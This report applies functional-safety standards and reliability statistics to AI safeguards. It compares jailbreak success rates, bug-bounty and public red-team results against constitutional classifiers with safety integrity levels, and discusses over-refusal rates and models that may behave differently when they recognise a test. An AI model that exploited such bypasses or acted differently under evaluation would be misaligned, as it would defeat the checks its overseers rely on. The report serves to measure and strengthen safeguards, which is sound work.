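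The Institution of Engineering and Technology, a British professional body, concluded in *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (2024) that developers will need alternative safety arguments to fill this gap. It listed ten topics to cover, including data, security and human factors, but cautioned that following its guidance might not be enough to comply fully with the law.

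#### The international standards

The main international document is ISO/IEC TR 5469, which India's standards body has reissued unchanged as the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024). It is a technical report, so it gives information and imposes no requirements. It sorts AI technology into three classes:

- Class I: developers can build and review it under existing safety standards.
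- Class II: existing standards are not enough, but developers can identify extra methods that reduce the risk sufficiently.
- Class III: no known set of methods reduces the risk sufficiently.

One product can contain components of different classes. The software libraries that do a neural network's arithmetic can be Class I, while a deep-learning model that uses them is more likely to be Class II or III.

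The document offers no solution for a Class III model that makes decisions inside a safety function or can affect one, even indirectly. Designers can apply the usual principles if they isolate the model so thoroughly that it can't affect the safety function. For example, a factory could let such a model steer a robot arm inside a locked cage, with a conventional switch that cuts the power when the door opens. Isolation is harder for a chatbot because its answers can themselves cause harm.

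An annex to the Bureau of Indian Standards document reviews which techniques in IEC 61508-3 still work. Most apply to the ordinary software around a model. For the model itself, coding standards are very difficult to apply and a formal proof of the whole model is hardly possible. Developers can measure MC/DC on the code that describes the model, but it is less informative than for conventional code, and they may still struggle to cover the range of possible inputs. Probabilistic testing is easier to apply. The developer has to set a target probability, choose a test set for measuring the actual probability, and specify that set systematically, with unintended behaviour in mind.

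ISO and IEC are preparing a successor, TS 22440, which will contain requirements. According to the project description in *Artificial intelligence*, from the German standards institute DIN, developers are to use it alongside existing safety standards. The third part of TS 22440, *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems*, gives examples of application. It was still a committee draft when its comment period closed in April 2026.

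#### Aviation

Aviation has the most detailed proposals, but they exclude the hardest cases. SAE International, an engineering standards body, and its European partner EUROCAE are writing a joint standard for machine learning in aircraft and air traffic control. SAE International and EUROCAE's *ARP6983 / ED-324* (2025), a presentation of the draft, describes a first issue that covers only models that learn from labelled examples and stop learning before they enter service. Developers can't use it above level C, and it doesn't cover information security or human factors. The committee planned to publish in June 2026, after working through about 1,800 comments from the first ballot. In October 2026, EUROCAE's *WG-114* page still listed the standard as a draft, with a target date of 31 December. A report on what it would take to cover reinforcement learning is due in June 2027.

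These limits would rule out most language model safeguards if someone tried to apply the standard to them. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is not a permitted technique. A classifier trained on labelled examples could meet the limits on technique, but its main task is to resist people trying to get past it, which the draft treats as a security matter. If its failure could contribute to many deaths, it would also belong above level C.

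The draft relies heavily on measured performance, and its presenters describe safety in machine learning as synonymous with performance at set thresholds. Conventional aircraft software gets much of its credibility from how people wrote and checked it. A learned model has less of this process to inspect, so its credibility depends more on test results.

The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) calls its approach "learning assurance". As Bezzecchi and colleagues describe its guidance, developers must show that their data suit the intended conditions of use, test the model on separate data, and put a numerical bound on how much worse it could perform on new inputs. They must also be able to trace how they produced each version, from the raw data to the finished model. Under its 2024 guidance, EASA would initially accept only models that had finished supervised learning before use, and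 it would accept none in components at levels A or B.

EASA has since expanded the range of AI uses it discusses more than the range it permits. It made its first formal proposal on trustworthy AI in November 2025 (EASA, 2026). According to Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation*, the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning in systems that assist or cooperate with people, and leaves reinforcement learning and generative AI for later. In June 2026 the agency released a draft of further guidance that addresses reinforcement learning and operations with no human present. The consultation ran until 12 August (EASA, 2026).

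The FAA has started with individual projects. It agreed with Collins Aerospace, an equipment maker, on how to certify a small neural network that suggests cruising altitudes to pilots. Collins and the FAA chose a level D function, whose advice the pilot can ignore. DO-178C does not require anyone to check the source code at level D, so the project did little to address the problem of tracing at higher levels.

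#### Medical devices

Learned models often need retraining, and evidence about the old version may not apply to the new one. Since December 2022, American law has allowed the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) to approve certain changes to a medical device in advance, through a predetermined change control plan. Under the FDA's guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, the manufacturer describes the planned changes, how it will make and test them, and their benefits and risks.

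For example, a company whose program detects bleeding in brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from a new type of scanner. The plan would specify the test images and the minimum share of bleeds that the new version must find. The company could release the new version without another application only if it passed this test.

The plan covers only changes that the manufacturer can describe beforehand and that keep the device within its intended use. A new version of a general-purpose language model would be hard to fit into such a plan, because its developers often learn what it can do only after training it.

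## How much testing would prove a failure rate?

Developers of learned models rely heavily on test results. The number of tests they need depends on the failure rate they want to claim and how confident they want to be in that claim.

Suppose a safety function fails on each demand with probability p, and the tests are independent of one another. The chance of passing n tests in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ. To be 95 per cent confident that the true failure probability is below p, the tester chooses n so that a function that fails with probability p would have only a 5 per cent chance of getting through:

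(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n ≈ 3/p

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. For 99 per cent confidence it becomes 4.6, the logarithm of 100. To claim that the fuel depot's shut-off valve fails on fewer than one demand in a thousand, the operator would need 3,000 successful closures in a row at 95 per cent confidence, or 4,600 at 99 per cent. Raising the confidence from 95 to 99 per cent therefore takes only about 50 per cent more tests, but every tenfold reduction in the claimed failure rate takes ten times as many.

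Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, apply the formula to the upper end of each safety integrity level (SIL), which is the least a function must achieve to enter the band. The last row adds aviation's one in a billion:

| Level | Failures per demand, below | Failure-free demands (95%) | Failure-free demands (99%) | Failures per hour, below | Failure-free hours (95%) | Failure-free hours (99%) |
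|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SIL 1 | 10⁻¹ | 30 | 46 | 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 460,000 |
| SIL 2 | 10⁻² | 300 | 460 | 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 4.6 million |
| SIL 3 | 10⁻³ | 3,000 | 4,600 | 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 46 million |
| SIL 4 | 10⁻⁴ | 30,000 | 46,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 300 million | 460 million |
| One in a billion | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 4.6 billion |

*Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics* (Daniels and Tudor, 2022) reproduces an annex to IEC 61508 on the same subject. The annex uses the lower end of each band, so its figures are ten times higher than those for the upper end. For SIL 4, it requires 300,000 failure-free demands at 95 per cent confidence. Anyone who claims to have run enough tests for a given level should specify which end of the band they mean.

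A failure during testing raises the number of tests needed but doesn't rule out the claim. With one failure and no repair, reaching 95 per cent confidence takes about 4.7/p tests. If the developer repairs the fault, the count starts again, because the earlier tests were of a different program.

### Ten billion hours

In 1993 Butler and Finelli used this kind of calculation to argue that nobody can establish the reliability of life-critical flight software by testing. They took a requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour flights. At that rate, a single copy on test would run for an average of about ten billion hours, or 1.14 million years, before it failed. With 10,000 copies running at once, the first failure would still take 114 years on average. Butler and Finelli thought that testers could rarely afford more than ten copies because the systems were so expensive.

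Even 114 years is an underestimate, because it is only the average wait for one failure. By the formula above, reaching 95 per cent confidence would take about 340 years with no failures. The requirement is ten times stricter than the FAA's limit of one in a billion per flight hour, but testing 10,000 copies against that limit would still take about 34 years at the same confidence.

Developers might hope to save time with a reliability growth model. They test a program, repair each fault they find, record how the failure rate falls, and extend the trend to predict the rate after the latest repair. Butler and Finelli applied this method to data from the experiment in which researchers removed a program's faults one at a time. On the fitted trend, each repair cut the failure rate to about a quarter of its previous value, so the program would reach the required rate of 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁵ per input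 after 23 repairs.

But the testers have to find the 23rd fault before they can repair it. That fault would cause a failure on only about one input in 100 trillion, so at ten inputs a second it would take 340,000 years to appear. For the six programs in the experiment, the wait for the last fault would range from 45,000 to 680,000 years, even if the trend held perfectly. The models fail because the last fault that must be repaired is nearly as rare as the failures that the requirement permits, so finding it takes nearly as long as testing the finished program.

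Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*, reached a similar conclusion by asking what a failure-free period entitles anyone to expect. Their answer was roughly the same period again, at even odds. Suppose the tester begins with no opinion about the failure rate and treats all values as equally likely. After t hours without a failure, the probability of a further s hours without one is:

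t ÷ (t + s)

If s equals t, this is one half. A flight computer that has run for 1,000 hours without failing has an even chance of lasting another 1,000, and one chance in eleven of lasting another 10,000. The chance of failure on the next ten-hour flight is one in a billion when t is about ten billion hours, which matches Butler and Finelli's figure. The same reasoning applies to separate demands. If an AI service's safeguards have refused 10,000 prohibited requests without a failure, the chance that they will refuse a million more of the same kind without a failure is about 1 per cent.

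A tester who has other evidence can start with an opinion about the failure rate. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) review their earlier paper, which considered reliability growth models, redundancy and good engineering practice alongside testing. Combining these supported stronger claims, but what engineers could show often still fell several orders of magnitude short of what the application required. The review found that this gap remained and that some requirements had become stricter. For example, the protection system of a proposed British reactor was required to fail on no more than one demand in a billion.

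Littlewood and Strigini also clarified that they had set no fixed limit on how low a failure rate anyone can show, though other writers often credit them with one, such as one failure in 10,000 or 100,000 demands. They call it absurd to apply one limit to every system. The lowest rate testers can show depends on the system and on how much evidence they can collect.

### Systems with rare demands and fast tests

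Butler and Finelli worked out an exception to their own argument. They kept the requirement of one failure in a billion ten-hour periods and assumed that each test takes a tenth of a second, but varied how often the system receives an input in use:

| Inputs in real use | Average test time to the first failure |
|---|---|
| 10 a second | 1.14 million years |
| 1 a second | 114,000 years |
| 1 a minute | 1,900 years |
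| 1 an hour | 31.7 years |
| 1 a day | 1.3 years |
| 1 a month | 16 days |

A system that acts once a month has few chances to fail in ten hours, so each action can have a much higher failure probability, and the tester needs far fewer trials. Butler and Finelli set this case aside because flight computers read many inputs a second. They also warned that slow systems usually take longer to process each input, and that someone has to judge whether each answer is correct.

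A language model's safeguards are closer to the bottom of this table than to the top. Each prohibited request is a separate demand, a test takes seconds, and a developer can run thousands at once. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (Liu, Didier and colleagues, 2026) cites a figure of over 2.5 billion messages a day for ChatGPT. At that pace, the 30,000 tests for SIL 4 would take about a second, the three million for a claimed failure rate of one in a million would take under two minutes, and the three billion for one in a billion would take 29 hours. At an invented price of a tenth of a cent per test, they would cost $30, $3,000 and $3 million.

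So for many claims about AI safeguards, a developer can run the required number of tests. Littlewood and Strigini had noticed the same change in conventional software by 2011, since faster and cheaper computers made very long simulated tests feasible. They concluded that people would instead doubt other things, such as whether the testing equipment works and whether the method of judging the answers can be trusted.

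### What the formula assumes

If a chatbot's safeguards refuse all 3,000 prohibited requests in a test, the formula gives a probability of failure on demand (PFD) below one in a thousand, with 95 per cent confidence. That conclusion holds only if the requests match real use, the trials are independent, every response is judged correctly, and the system stays the same.

#### Matching real use

Ladkin and Littlewood insist that the test inputs must have the same distribution as the inputs in future use, and that a close resemblance is not enough. They describe software that enters a maintenance mode when it receives a particular combination of inputs. That combination never appears in the records of normal operation, so the records look perfect. If a new customer's equipment occasionally sends it, the software stops doing its job.

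A jailbreak can have the same effect on the chatbot. Suppose the 3,000 test requests were all plainly worded, but one real request in a hundred uses a jailbreak that works half the time. The PFD is then at least one in 200, five times the bound from the tests. Attackers search for jailbreaks that the tests missed, and the model may also recognise a test and behave differently.

The mismatch can arise without malice. Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) found in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* that rewording a request, without trying to get past the safeguards, could change the probability of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. A developer who writes all the test requests in one style may therefore measure a failure rate that applies only to that style.

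#### Independent trials

Repeating a small number of requests is an easy way to produce a large number of tests. Suppose the developer wrote 30 requests and sent each one 100 times. The 3,000 results would amount to only 30 tests of which requests get through. If one in twenty of the requests that people actually send always gets through, the PFD is 5 per cent, but there is a 21 per cent chance that none of the 30 is among them and the chatbot would pass all 3,000 tests.

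Asking each question only once can also miss harmful answers that a model gives only some of the time. Angell and colleagues put 313 harmful requests, without jailbreaks, to five small openly available models. When they took only each model's most likely answer, between 0.3 and 16.6 per cent of the requests produced a harmful one. When they sampled 10,000 answers to each request, between 17.9 and 99.5 per cent of the requests produced at least one. Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B tied at 1.6 per cent on the single answer but reached 74 and 64 per cent after repeated sampling.

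These higher figures are not failure probabilities. A request that produces one harmful answer in 10,000 tries has a PFD of about one in 10,000, which is at the boundary of SIL 4. It is still dangerous because one person can send the same request thousands of times and needs only one harmful answer.

Memory can also make trials depend on each other. Daniels and Tudor describe a program that works 65,535 times in a row and then fails on the next run because a counter overflows. Ladkin and Littlewood accept statistical testing for software that returns to a known starting state after each use, as many nuclear protection systems do. A chatbot that starts every conversation afresh comes close to meeting this condition, provided the tester counts a whole conversation as one trial. If the chatbot remembers earlier conversations, its answers may depend on months of history, so it doesn't meet the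 condition.

The same problem affects AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own. Daniels and Tudor point out that running a million copies of a program for an hour each gives little evidence about whether one copy will run safely for days. Three million short conversations would likewise be poor evidence about an agent that works for a week.

#### Correct verdicts

The formula works only if the tester detects every failure. People can't read three million answers, so developers usually have another model judge them. If the judge catches a random half of the harmful answers, then 3,000 answers with none flagged support a bound of one in 500 instead of one in a thousand. A developer who knows the judge's error rate can easily correct for this. But if the judge never recognises a certain kind of harmful answer, further tests with the same judge won't reveal it.

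False alarms are a more practical problem. A judge that wrongly flags one refusal in 200 would produce 15 false alarms in 3,000 tests and 15,000 in three million. Someone would have to read them all, because a single real failure among them would change the result. In tests for very low failure rates, this checking could easily cost more than running the model.

#### An unchanged system

Daniels and Tudor say that any change to the software restarts the count unless the developer can show why the earlier results still apply. Such changes include retraining the model, updating a classifier, and rewriting the standing instructions that the chatbot receives with every conversation. AI developers have an advantage over aircraft makers because they can rerun 3,000 tests overnight, although they can't rerun a year of service history that way.

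User behavior can change too. If a new jailbreak spreads after the tests, for example, the PFD rises even though the model hasn't changed.

Daniels and Tudor regard these assumptions as unwarranted for most software, and conclude that many reliability models deserve no confidence. Ladkin and Littlewood defend the mathematics but set strict conditions for using it. In one of their examples, a client wants to use an operating system at SIL 3 and has logs of about 100 million failure-free hours, over three times what the table requires. They reject the argument that these logs are sufficient, because each run from start-up to shut-down counts as a single very long input and the client's future runs will not repeat the old ones. The two sides therefore disagree more about how often real software meets the conditions than about when the formula applies. Short, separate conversations with a chatbot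 meet more of these conditions than an operating system does, but a chatbot's users are harder to predict.

### Estimating failures too rare to observe

Some failures are so rare that testing for them directly would cost too much, especially if people have to check the answers. Researchers have developed several ways to estimate failure rates too low to observe directly.

#### Extending a trend

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025, mostly Anthropic researchers) uses tests on a few requests to forecast how a model will behave over many. A model can answer the same request differently each time, so the paper defines a request's elicitation probability as the share of the model's answers to it that show the unwanted behaviour. Most requests have a very low elicitation probability, and much of the risk comes from the few with the highest. The researchers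 therefore measure the elicitation probabilities of 100 to 1,000 requests, fit a line to the ten highest after a logarithmic transformation, and extend the line to make the forecast.

Suppose, to use invented numbers, that the riskiest request in a hundred produces a harmful answer once in 10⁶ tries, and the riskiest in a thousand does so once in 10⁴. The exponent has fallen by a third, from 6 to 4. The method assumes that it will fall by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of requests. The riskiest request in 10,000 would then produce a harmful answer about once in 460 tries, and the riskiest in 100,000 about once in 60. A developer who saw no failures in the original test could therefore still expect harmful answers in a larger deployment.

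To check the forecasts, Jones and colleagues generated up to 100,000 requests for information about dangerous substances. Their forecast of the highest elicitation probability was within a factor of ten of the true value 72 per cent of the time. When they used 900 requests to predict the result for 90,000, 86 per cent of misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten. The average error across all settings was a factor of about 50, so some forecasts were far off. Underestimates are more dangerous than overestimates because they make an unsafe system look safe. The method underestimated 34 per cent of the time, compared with 72 per cent for a simpler curve fitted to all the data.

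An error of a factor of ten spans a whole SIL band, so even a typical good forecast could put a safeguard in the wrong band. Jones and colleagues also extrapolated over at most three orders of magnitude, and always drew the test requests and the later ones from the same source. Extrapolating from 1,000 requests to a day's traffic of 2.5 billion would cover more than six orders of magnitude, and users may change their behaviour.

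#### Making the failure more common

Importance sampling makes a rare failure more frequent, then corrects for the increase. If a researcher samples in a way that makes a particular harmful answer a thousand times more likely, each occurrence counts as a thousandth of a failure. The resulting failure rate is correct on average, and the researcher sees enough failures to estimate it.

*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) compares this approach with activation extrapolation, which doesn't require finding any failures. In the method's main version, they recorded a model's activations (the numbers inside it as it processes an input) on ordinary inputs. They split each recording into two parts and calculated what would happen if any first part could occur with any second part, so about 65,000 recordings provide over four billion artificial cases.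 The calculation is accurate only if the two parts vary independently.

Wu and Hilton tested both approaches on very small models, for outputs with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They knew the true values because they had run each model on over four billion inputs. Both approaches beat ordinary sampling with the same budget, and importance sampling did best. The outputs were single tokens (words or parts of words), so the result doesn't show that either approach works for a long harmful answer.

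Two years later, *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (Parulekar and Liu, 2026) found problems with both methods on the same test. Importance sampling often found no examples of the rarest outputs and so estimated their probability as zero. Wu and Hilton had adjusted such estimates before scoring them, but the adjustment used the true probabilities, which a developer would not have. Activation extrapolation avoided zeros but tended to overestimate probabilities, most of all for the rarest outputs.

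Parulekar and Liu proposed a method that divides a rare event into a series of more common steps. A one-in-a-billion event, for example, could be split into nine successive steps, each with a probability of one in ten, which a researcher can estimate from a modest sample. They applied the method to a model's activations. Their estimates were less biased than those from activation extrapolation, an older method, but their errors varied more from one output to another. Which method was better depended on how harmful each kind of error was. If underestimating a danger was much worse than overestimating it, activation extrapolation's tendency to overestimate became an advantage.

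#### Estimating whole answers

Newer methods work with complete answers from larger models. Angell and colleagues used importance sampling, in which they sampled answers from a deliberately less safe version of the model under test and weighted each one by how likely the original model was to give it. Their method needed 10 to 20 times fewer answers than direct sampling to produce matching estimates, and it could estimate a probability of about one in 10,000 from 500 answers. They checked most of these results against 10,000 direct samples per request, which is too few to confirm estimates much below one in 10,000.

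Liu and colleagues (October 2026) describe a method that needs no second model. It pauses the original model partway through many answers and devotes more of the remaining computation to those that seem to be heading towards the failure. Suppose 10 of 1,000 partial answers look suspicious. The method might replace them with 500 copies that share their original weight of 1 per cent, and keep 500 of the other answers, which share the remaining 99 per cent. The model then continues all 1,000 as usual, and the estimated failure rate is the total weight of the answers that end in failure.

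Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is correct on average however badly the method picks out suspicious answers, and that poor choices only make it less precise. A single run can still find no failures and return zero, so a developer would need several runs before relying on a very low figure.

Both methods estimate the risk of one fixed request at a time. To get a PFD, the developer has to average the results over the prohibited requests people actually send, weighted by how often they send each one. If those weights were wrong, the PFD would be wrong even if the estimate for each request were very precise.

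## How do classifier bypass rates compare with engineering targets?

A probability of failure on demand (PFD) is an average over the prohibited requests that people really send. Published tests of classifiers mostly use requests that testers designed to get through, and they report one of four other measures:

| Measure | What the tester counts | What the number depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Attack success rate | Successful attempts, as a share of a set of attacks | Which attacks are in the set |
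| Vulnerability discovery rate | Distinct serious bypasses, divided by the queries testers submitted while looking for them | How many queries the testers spend on each idea |
| Effort to a universal jailbreak | Hours or money spent before finding one strategy that works on most or all prohibited questions in a domain | Who is searching, and what others have already published |
| Pass rate of a known method | Successes when someone reuses a bypass that already works | Whether the developer has fixed it |

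Mixing up these measures makes results seem to contradict each other. In July 2026, Constantin reported in *No AI model is fully resistant to bioweapon queries, Cisco found* (2026) that researchers at Cisco, a maker of network equipment, had got past the safeguards of major chatbots within five turns of conversation, with attack success rates of up to 88 per cent. Two days later FAR.AI, a non-profit that researches AI security, announced in *FAR.AI Launches AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) that it had found no universal jailbreak in two of the four leading models it tested. Both results can be right, because a persistent user may get some dangerous answers out of a model even if no single strategy works across a whole domain.

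### Anthropic's first tests

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, trains what it calls constitutional classifiers. A language model generates training examples for them from a list of permitted and prohibited kinds of content. In the first version, one classifier checked the user's input and another checked the model's output as it appeared.

Anthropic's researchers generated 10,000 synthetic attacks to test a Claude model. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that 86 per cent succeeded when the model had only its safety training, and 4.4 per cent succeeded when classifiers also guarded it.

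The sampling error on the second figure is about half a percentage point either way, but the choice of attacks matters much more. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, the paper behind these results, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) aimed all the attacks at ten questions about chemical weapons. They also discarded attacks that failed against a model with no safety training, which raises the success rate. When they instead replayed a sample of attempts by human testers, safety training alone let through about 14 per cent, and adding classifiers cut this to 0.5 per cent. The share of attacks that got past safety training alone was therefore about six times higher in the first test, although the two tests also graded answers differently.

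The human attempts came from a bug bounty, a scheme that pays outsiders to find flaws. Sharma and colleagues invited 405 people and estimate that 183 took an active part, spending about 4,720 hours in total (90 per cent interval 3,242 to 7,417). They offered up to $15,000 for a jailbreak that drew answers to ten prohibited questions, each at least half as detailed as an unguarded model's. None of the 113 reports contained a jailbreak that met this standard for all ten. However, this prototype refused about 44 per cent of the traffic on Claude's public website, far too much for a usable product.

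One reported bypass seemed to succeed at first. The classifier had correctly flagged the harmful text, but a programming error let the system send up to 128 more tokens after the flag. In safety engineering terms, the sensor and logic solver worked, but the final element acted too late.

In February 2025 Anthropic opened a guarded model to the public for a week. The challenge had eight questions, and an automatic grader told participants straight away whether an answer was detailed enough to count. Anthropic counted 339 participants who passed at least one question, and estimated that they spent about 3,700 hours. Nobody passed all eight in the first five days, but four participants did so in the last two. The company judged one of their methods to be a universal jailbreak and another to be on the borderline. (In Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers*, the company later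 attributed the one universal jailbreak to a bug bounty, but the 2025 account is more detailed and names the winners.)

### Discovery rates in 2026

A year later, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) reported tests of four designs. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got answers to at least six of eight prohibited questions, each with at least half the detail an unguarded model would give.

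The last-generation design read inputs and outputs separately, while the exchange classifier reads each output together with its input. In the two-stage design, a small classifier screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a larger classifier. The final system replaces the small classifier with a probe that reads the main model's internal signals, and combines the probe's score with the larger classifier's.

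| Design | High-risk vulnerabilities | Testers' queries | Per 100,000 queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last generation | 13 | 695,000 | 1.9 | 1.0 to 3.2 |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.9 | 0.1 to 3.2 |
| Two-stage | 5 | 569,000 | 0.9 | 0.3 to 2.1 |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.5 | 0.01 to 2.8 |

The four intervals, which follow from the counts if discoveries happen independently and at a constant rate, all overlap. If the final system were no harder to bypass than the last generation, there would still be about a 15 per cent chance that at most one of the 14 vulnerabilities found in the two designs would be in the final system. The same calculation gives 25 per cent for the exchange classifier and 11 per cent for the two-stage design. Pooling the three newer designs, which had 8 vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, lowers the chance to about 4.5 per cent. This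 is modest evidence that the newer approach is harder to bypass, but it doesn't show which of the newer designs is best.

Even this probably overstates how much the data can show, because each tester sends many related queries and the rules changed between campaigns. For the last two designs, Cunningham and colleagues raised the maximum reward to $35,000, replaced four of the eight questions, and gave testers sample questions with marking schemes. They also cut the rewards for attacks that worked on fewer questions. Some of these changes would tend to increase the number of vulnerabilities found, and others would tend to reduce it.

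The final system ranks first by discovery rate, but the exchange classifier ranks first by discovery time. Testers reported that the one attack that worked on all eight questions against the exchange classifier took 100 hours to develop, while the four such attacks against the previous generation took 27 hours on average. The single vulnerability in the final system took 30 hours to find. Each ranking rests on only one or two discoveries.

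Testers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the final system without finding a universal jailbreak. In the bounty, no single attack on the two-stage design got answers to every question in nearly as much detail as an unguarded model would give. But according to a footnote in the paper, expert testers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the two-stage design, using automated tools and substantial effort. The figure of 5 in 569,000 does not include their discoveries. A discovery rate depends on who took part as well as on the classifiers, and for this design the sample did not include the most capable attackers.

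### SIL 1 or SIL 4?

Treated as failure probabilities, these figures fall at opposite ends of the table of safety integrity levels (SILs). An attack success rate of 4.4 per cent (0.044) falls in SIL 1, the weakest band, while a rate of thirteen vulnerabilities in 695,000 queries (0.000019) falls in SIL 4, the strongest. The two figures differ by a factor of about 2,400, although they describe classifiers of the same basic design. The three newer designs would have failure rates below the range SIL 4 covers, and no engineer would credit a single software-based protection with a rate that low.

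The first reading is crude, but it divides failures by attempts, as a probability of failure on demand (PFD) does. It would be a PFD if people's real requests resembled the synthetic attacks. They almost certainly don't, since most people with a prohibited question presumably start by asking it directly.

The second reading fails because it divides discoveries by attempts. Suppose a thief opens a four-digit combination lock on the 5,000th try. The discovery rate is one in 5,000, but the thief can now open the lock every time. Similarly, a tester who finds a bypass can reuse it on other prohibited questions and share it with others, but it still counts as only one discovery.

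The number of queries is also a poor count of demands, because most of a tester's queries are drafts and experiments on the way to an attack. If testers used a program to generate ten times as many variations of each idea and found nothing more, the discovery rate would fall to a tenth, although the classifiers would be just as easy to bypass. The nearest equivalent in conventional software is the number of faults found per hour of testing. That number helps developers decide whether to keep looking, but Butler and Finelli's experiments showed that developers can learn little from it about the failures that remain.

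To get from a discovery to a PFD, the developer needs two further numbers:

PFD ≥ share of prohibited requests that use the bypass × its pass rate

*Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that an already known bypass passed deployed biology classifiers 92 to 100 per cent of the time, in a test of 25 requests on each of three models. At 92 per cent, if one prohibited request in 1,000 used such a bypass, the PFD would be at least 0.0009, in SIL 3. If one in ten did, it would be at least 0.09, at the weak end of SIL 1. Even with identical classifiers, the PFD would depend on how many people have the bypass, which no test of the classifiers can measure.

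### One campaign as one demand

Attackers don't usually stop at the first refusal, so it makes more sense to treat one determined attacker's whole campaign as the demand than to treat each request as one. The safeguard fails if the attacker gets detailed answers to most of the questions the project requires. Sending more queries within a campaign adds no demands, and reusing an old bypass in a new campaign counts as a new failure. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum et al., 2025) uses a similar unit, the "misuse attempt", in which a novice with less than $30,000 spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

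With this unit, the developer can set a target in the usual way. To use invented numbers, suppose 50 such campaigns take place each year and society would tolerate one success in 1,000 years.

0.001 successes per year ÷ 50 campaigns per year = 0.00002

The safeguards may fail in one campaign out of 50,000, which puts the target in SIL 4. Three of Anthropic's tests allow a rough comparison:

| Test | Result | Chance of failure per campaign | Multiple of the target |
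|---|---|---|---|
| Bug bounty, prototype classifiers | 0 of 183 active participants succeeded | Below 1.6% (95% confidence) | Up to 800 |
| Public challenge, 2025 | 4 of 339 participants passed every question | 1.2% | 590 |
| Final system, 2026 | 1 high-risk vulnerability in 1,736 hours | 5.6% for a campaign of 100 hours | 2,800 |

The figure in the last row assumes that testers find vulnerabilities at a constant rate of one per 1,736 hours, so the chance of finding one within 100 hours is 1 − e^(−100/1,736), or 5.6 per cent. Because testers found only one vulnerability, the 95 per cent interval is wide, from 0.15 to 27 per cent. Even the lower bound is about 70 times the target. The final system looks worse than the older ones only because its figure is for a longer campaign. Participants in the public challenge spent about 11 hours each on average, and over 11 hours the final system's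 figure would be 0.6 per cent.

Nobody succeeded in the bounty, so the result is compatible with a safeguard that meets the target, but the bounty was far too small to show that it does. To show this with 95 per cent confidence, a developer would need 150,000 unsuccessful campaigns in a row, by the formula for failure-free tests. At the bounty's average of about 26 hours per participant, that would take 3.9 million hours, or roughly 1,900 years of full-time work. A developer can run three million short automated tests in an afternoon, but a skilled person's campaign takes days, and the shortage of testers makes it about as hard to prove that a safeguard meets the target as to prove some of the claims about aircraft.

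Real attackers might do worse than these testers. The automatic grader told participants in the public challenge which answers were good enough, whereas an attacker would have to find out by following the instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged throughout that challenge, and says that in real use it could investigate users who repeatedly set them off and fix weaknesses as they appeared. But some attackers may have more time, money or skill than a bounty hunter, as the experts outside the bounty did. These differences could plausibly raise or lower the failure probability by a factor of ten, but they are less likely to close a gap of a factor of several hundred.

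However, the target may be too strict, because an attacker who has the answers still has to obtain materials and carry out difficult work. Suppose that only one successful campaign in 100 would lead to an attack, and that society would tolerate one attack, rather than one successful campaign, in 1,000 years. The required PFD would then be 0.002, which falls in SIL 2. The estimate of 5.6 per cent would still be 28 times too high, but the bottom of its interval would just meet the target. A developer could show that its classifiers meet this weaker target by running 1,500 campaigns without a failure, or about 39,000 hours of testing. This would take around eight times the effort of the bug bounty, which would be expensive but feasible.

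The comparison therefore shows that published tests do not place these classifiers in SIL 4. It isn't enough to place them in SIL 1 or SIL 2 with any confidence, because their rating depends on how long attackers persist and what other obstacles they face.

### False refusals as spurious trips

Engineers call it a spurious trip when a safety function acts without cause, as a classifier does when it blocks a harmless request. Staff tired of spurious trips may switch the protection off, and developers may loosen a classifier if its false blocks are driving customers away.

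A classifier's bypass rate and trip rate are linked because it gives each exchange a score, and the developer chooses the score at which it blocks. A lower threshold stops more attacks but also more harmless requests. A bypass rate therefore means little without the trip rate for the same version. The prototype that survived the bug bounty refused about 44 per cent of requests. The version that let through 4.4 per cent of synthetic attacks increased refusals by only 0.38 percentage points. That increase amounts to about 19 extra refusals in a sample of 5,000 conversations and was not statistically significant.

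The final 2026 system flagged 0.05 per cent of queries, or 500 per million, when Cunningham and colleagues ran it alongside the live service for Claude Sonnet 4.5 in December 2025. Anthropic describes this as an 87 per cent drop from the original classifiers. But compared with the researchers' own version of the last-generation design, which had a refusal rate of 0.073 per cent, the drop is about a third. The exchange classifier and the two-stage design had slightly lower rates than the final system, at 0.038 and 0.036 per cent. The final system's main advantage is that it needs only about a fortieth of the exchange classifier's computation.

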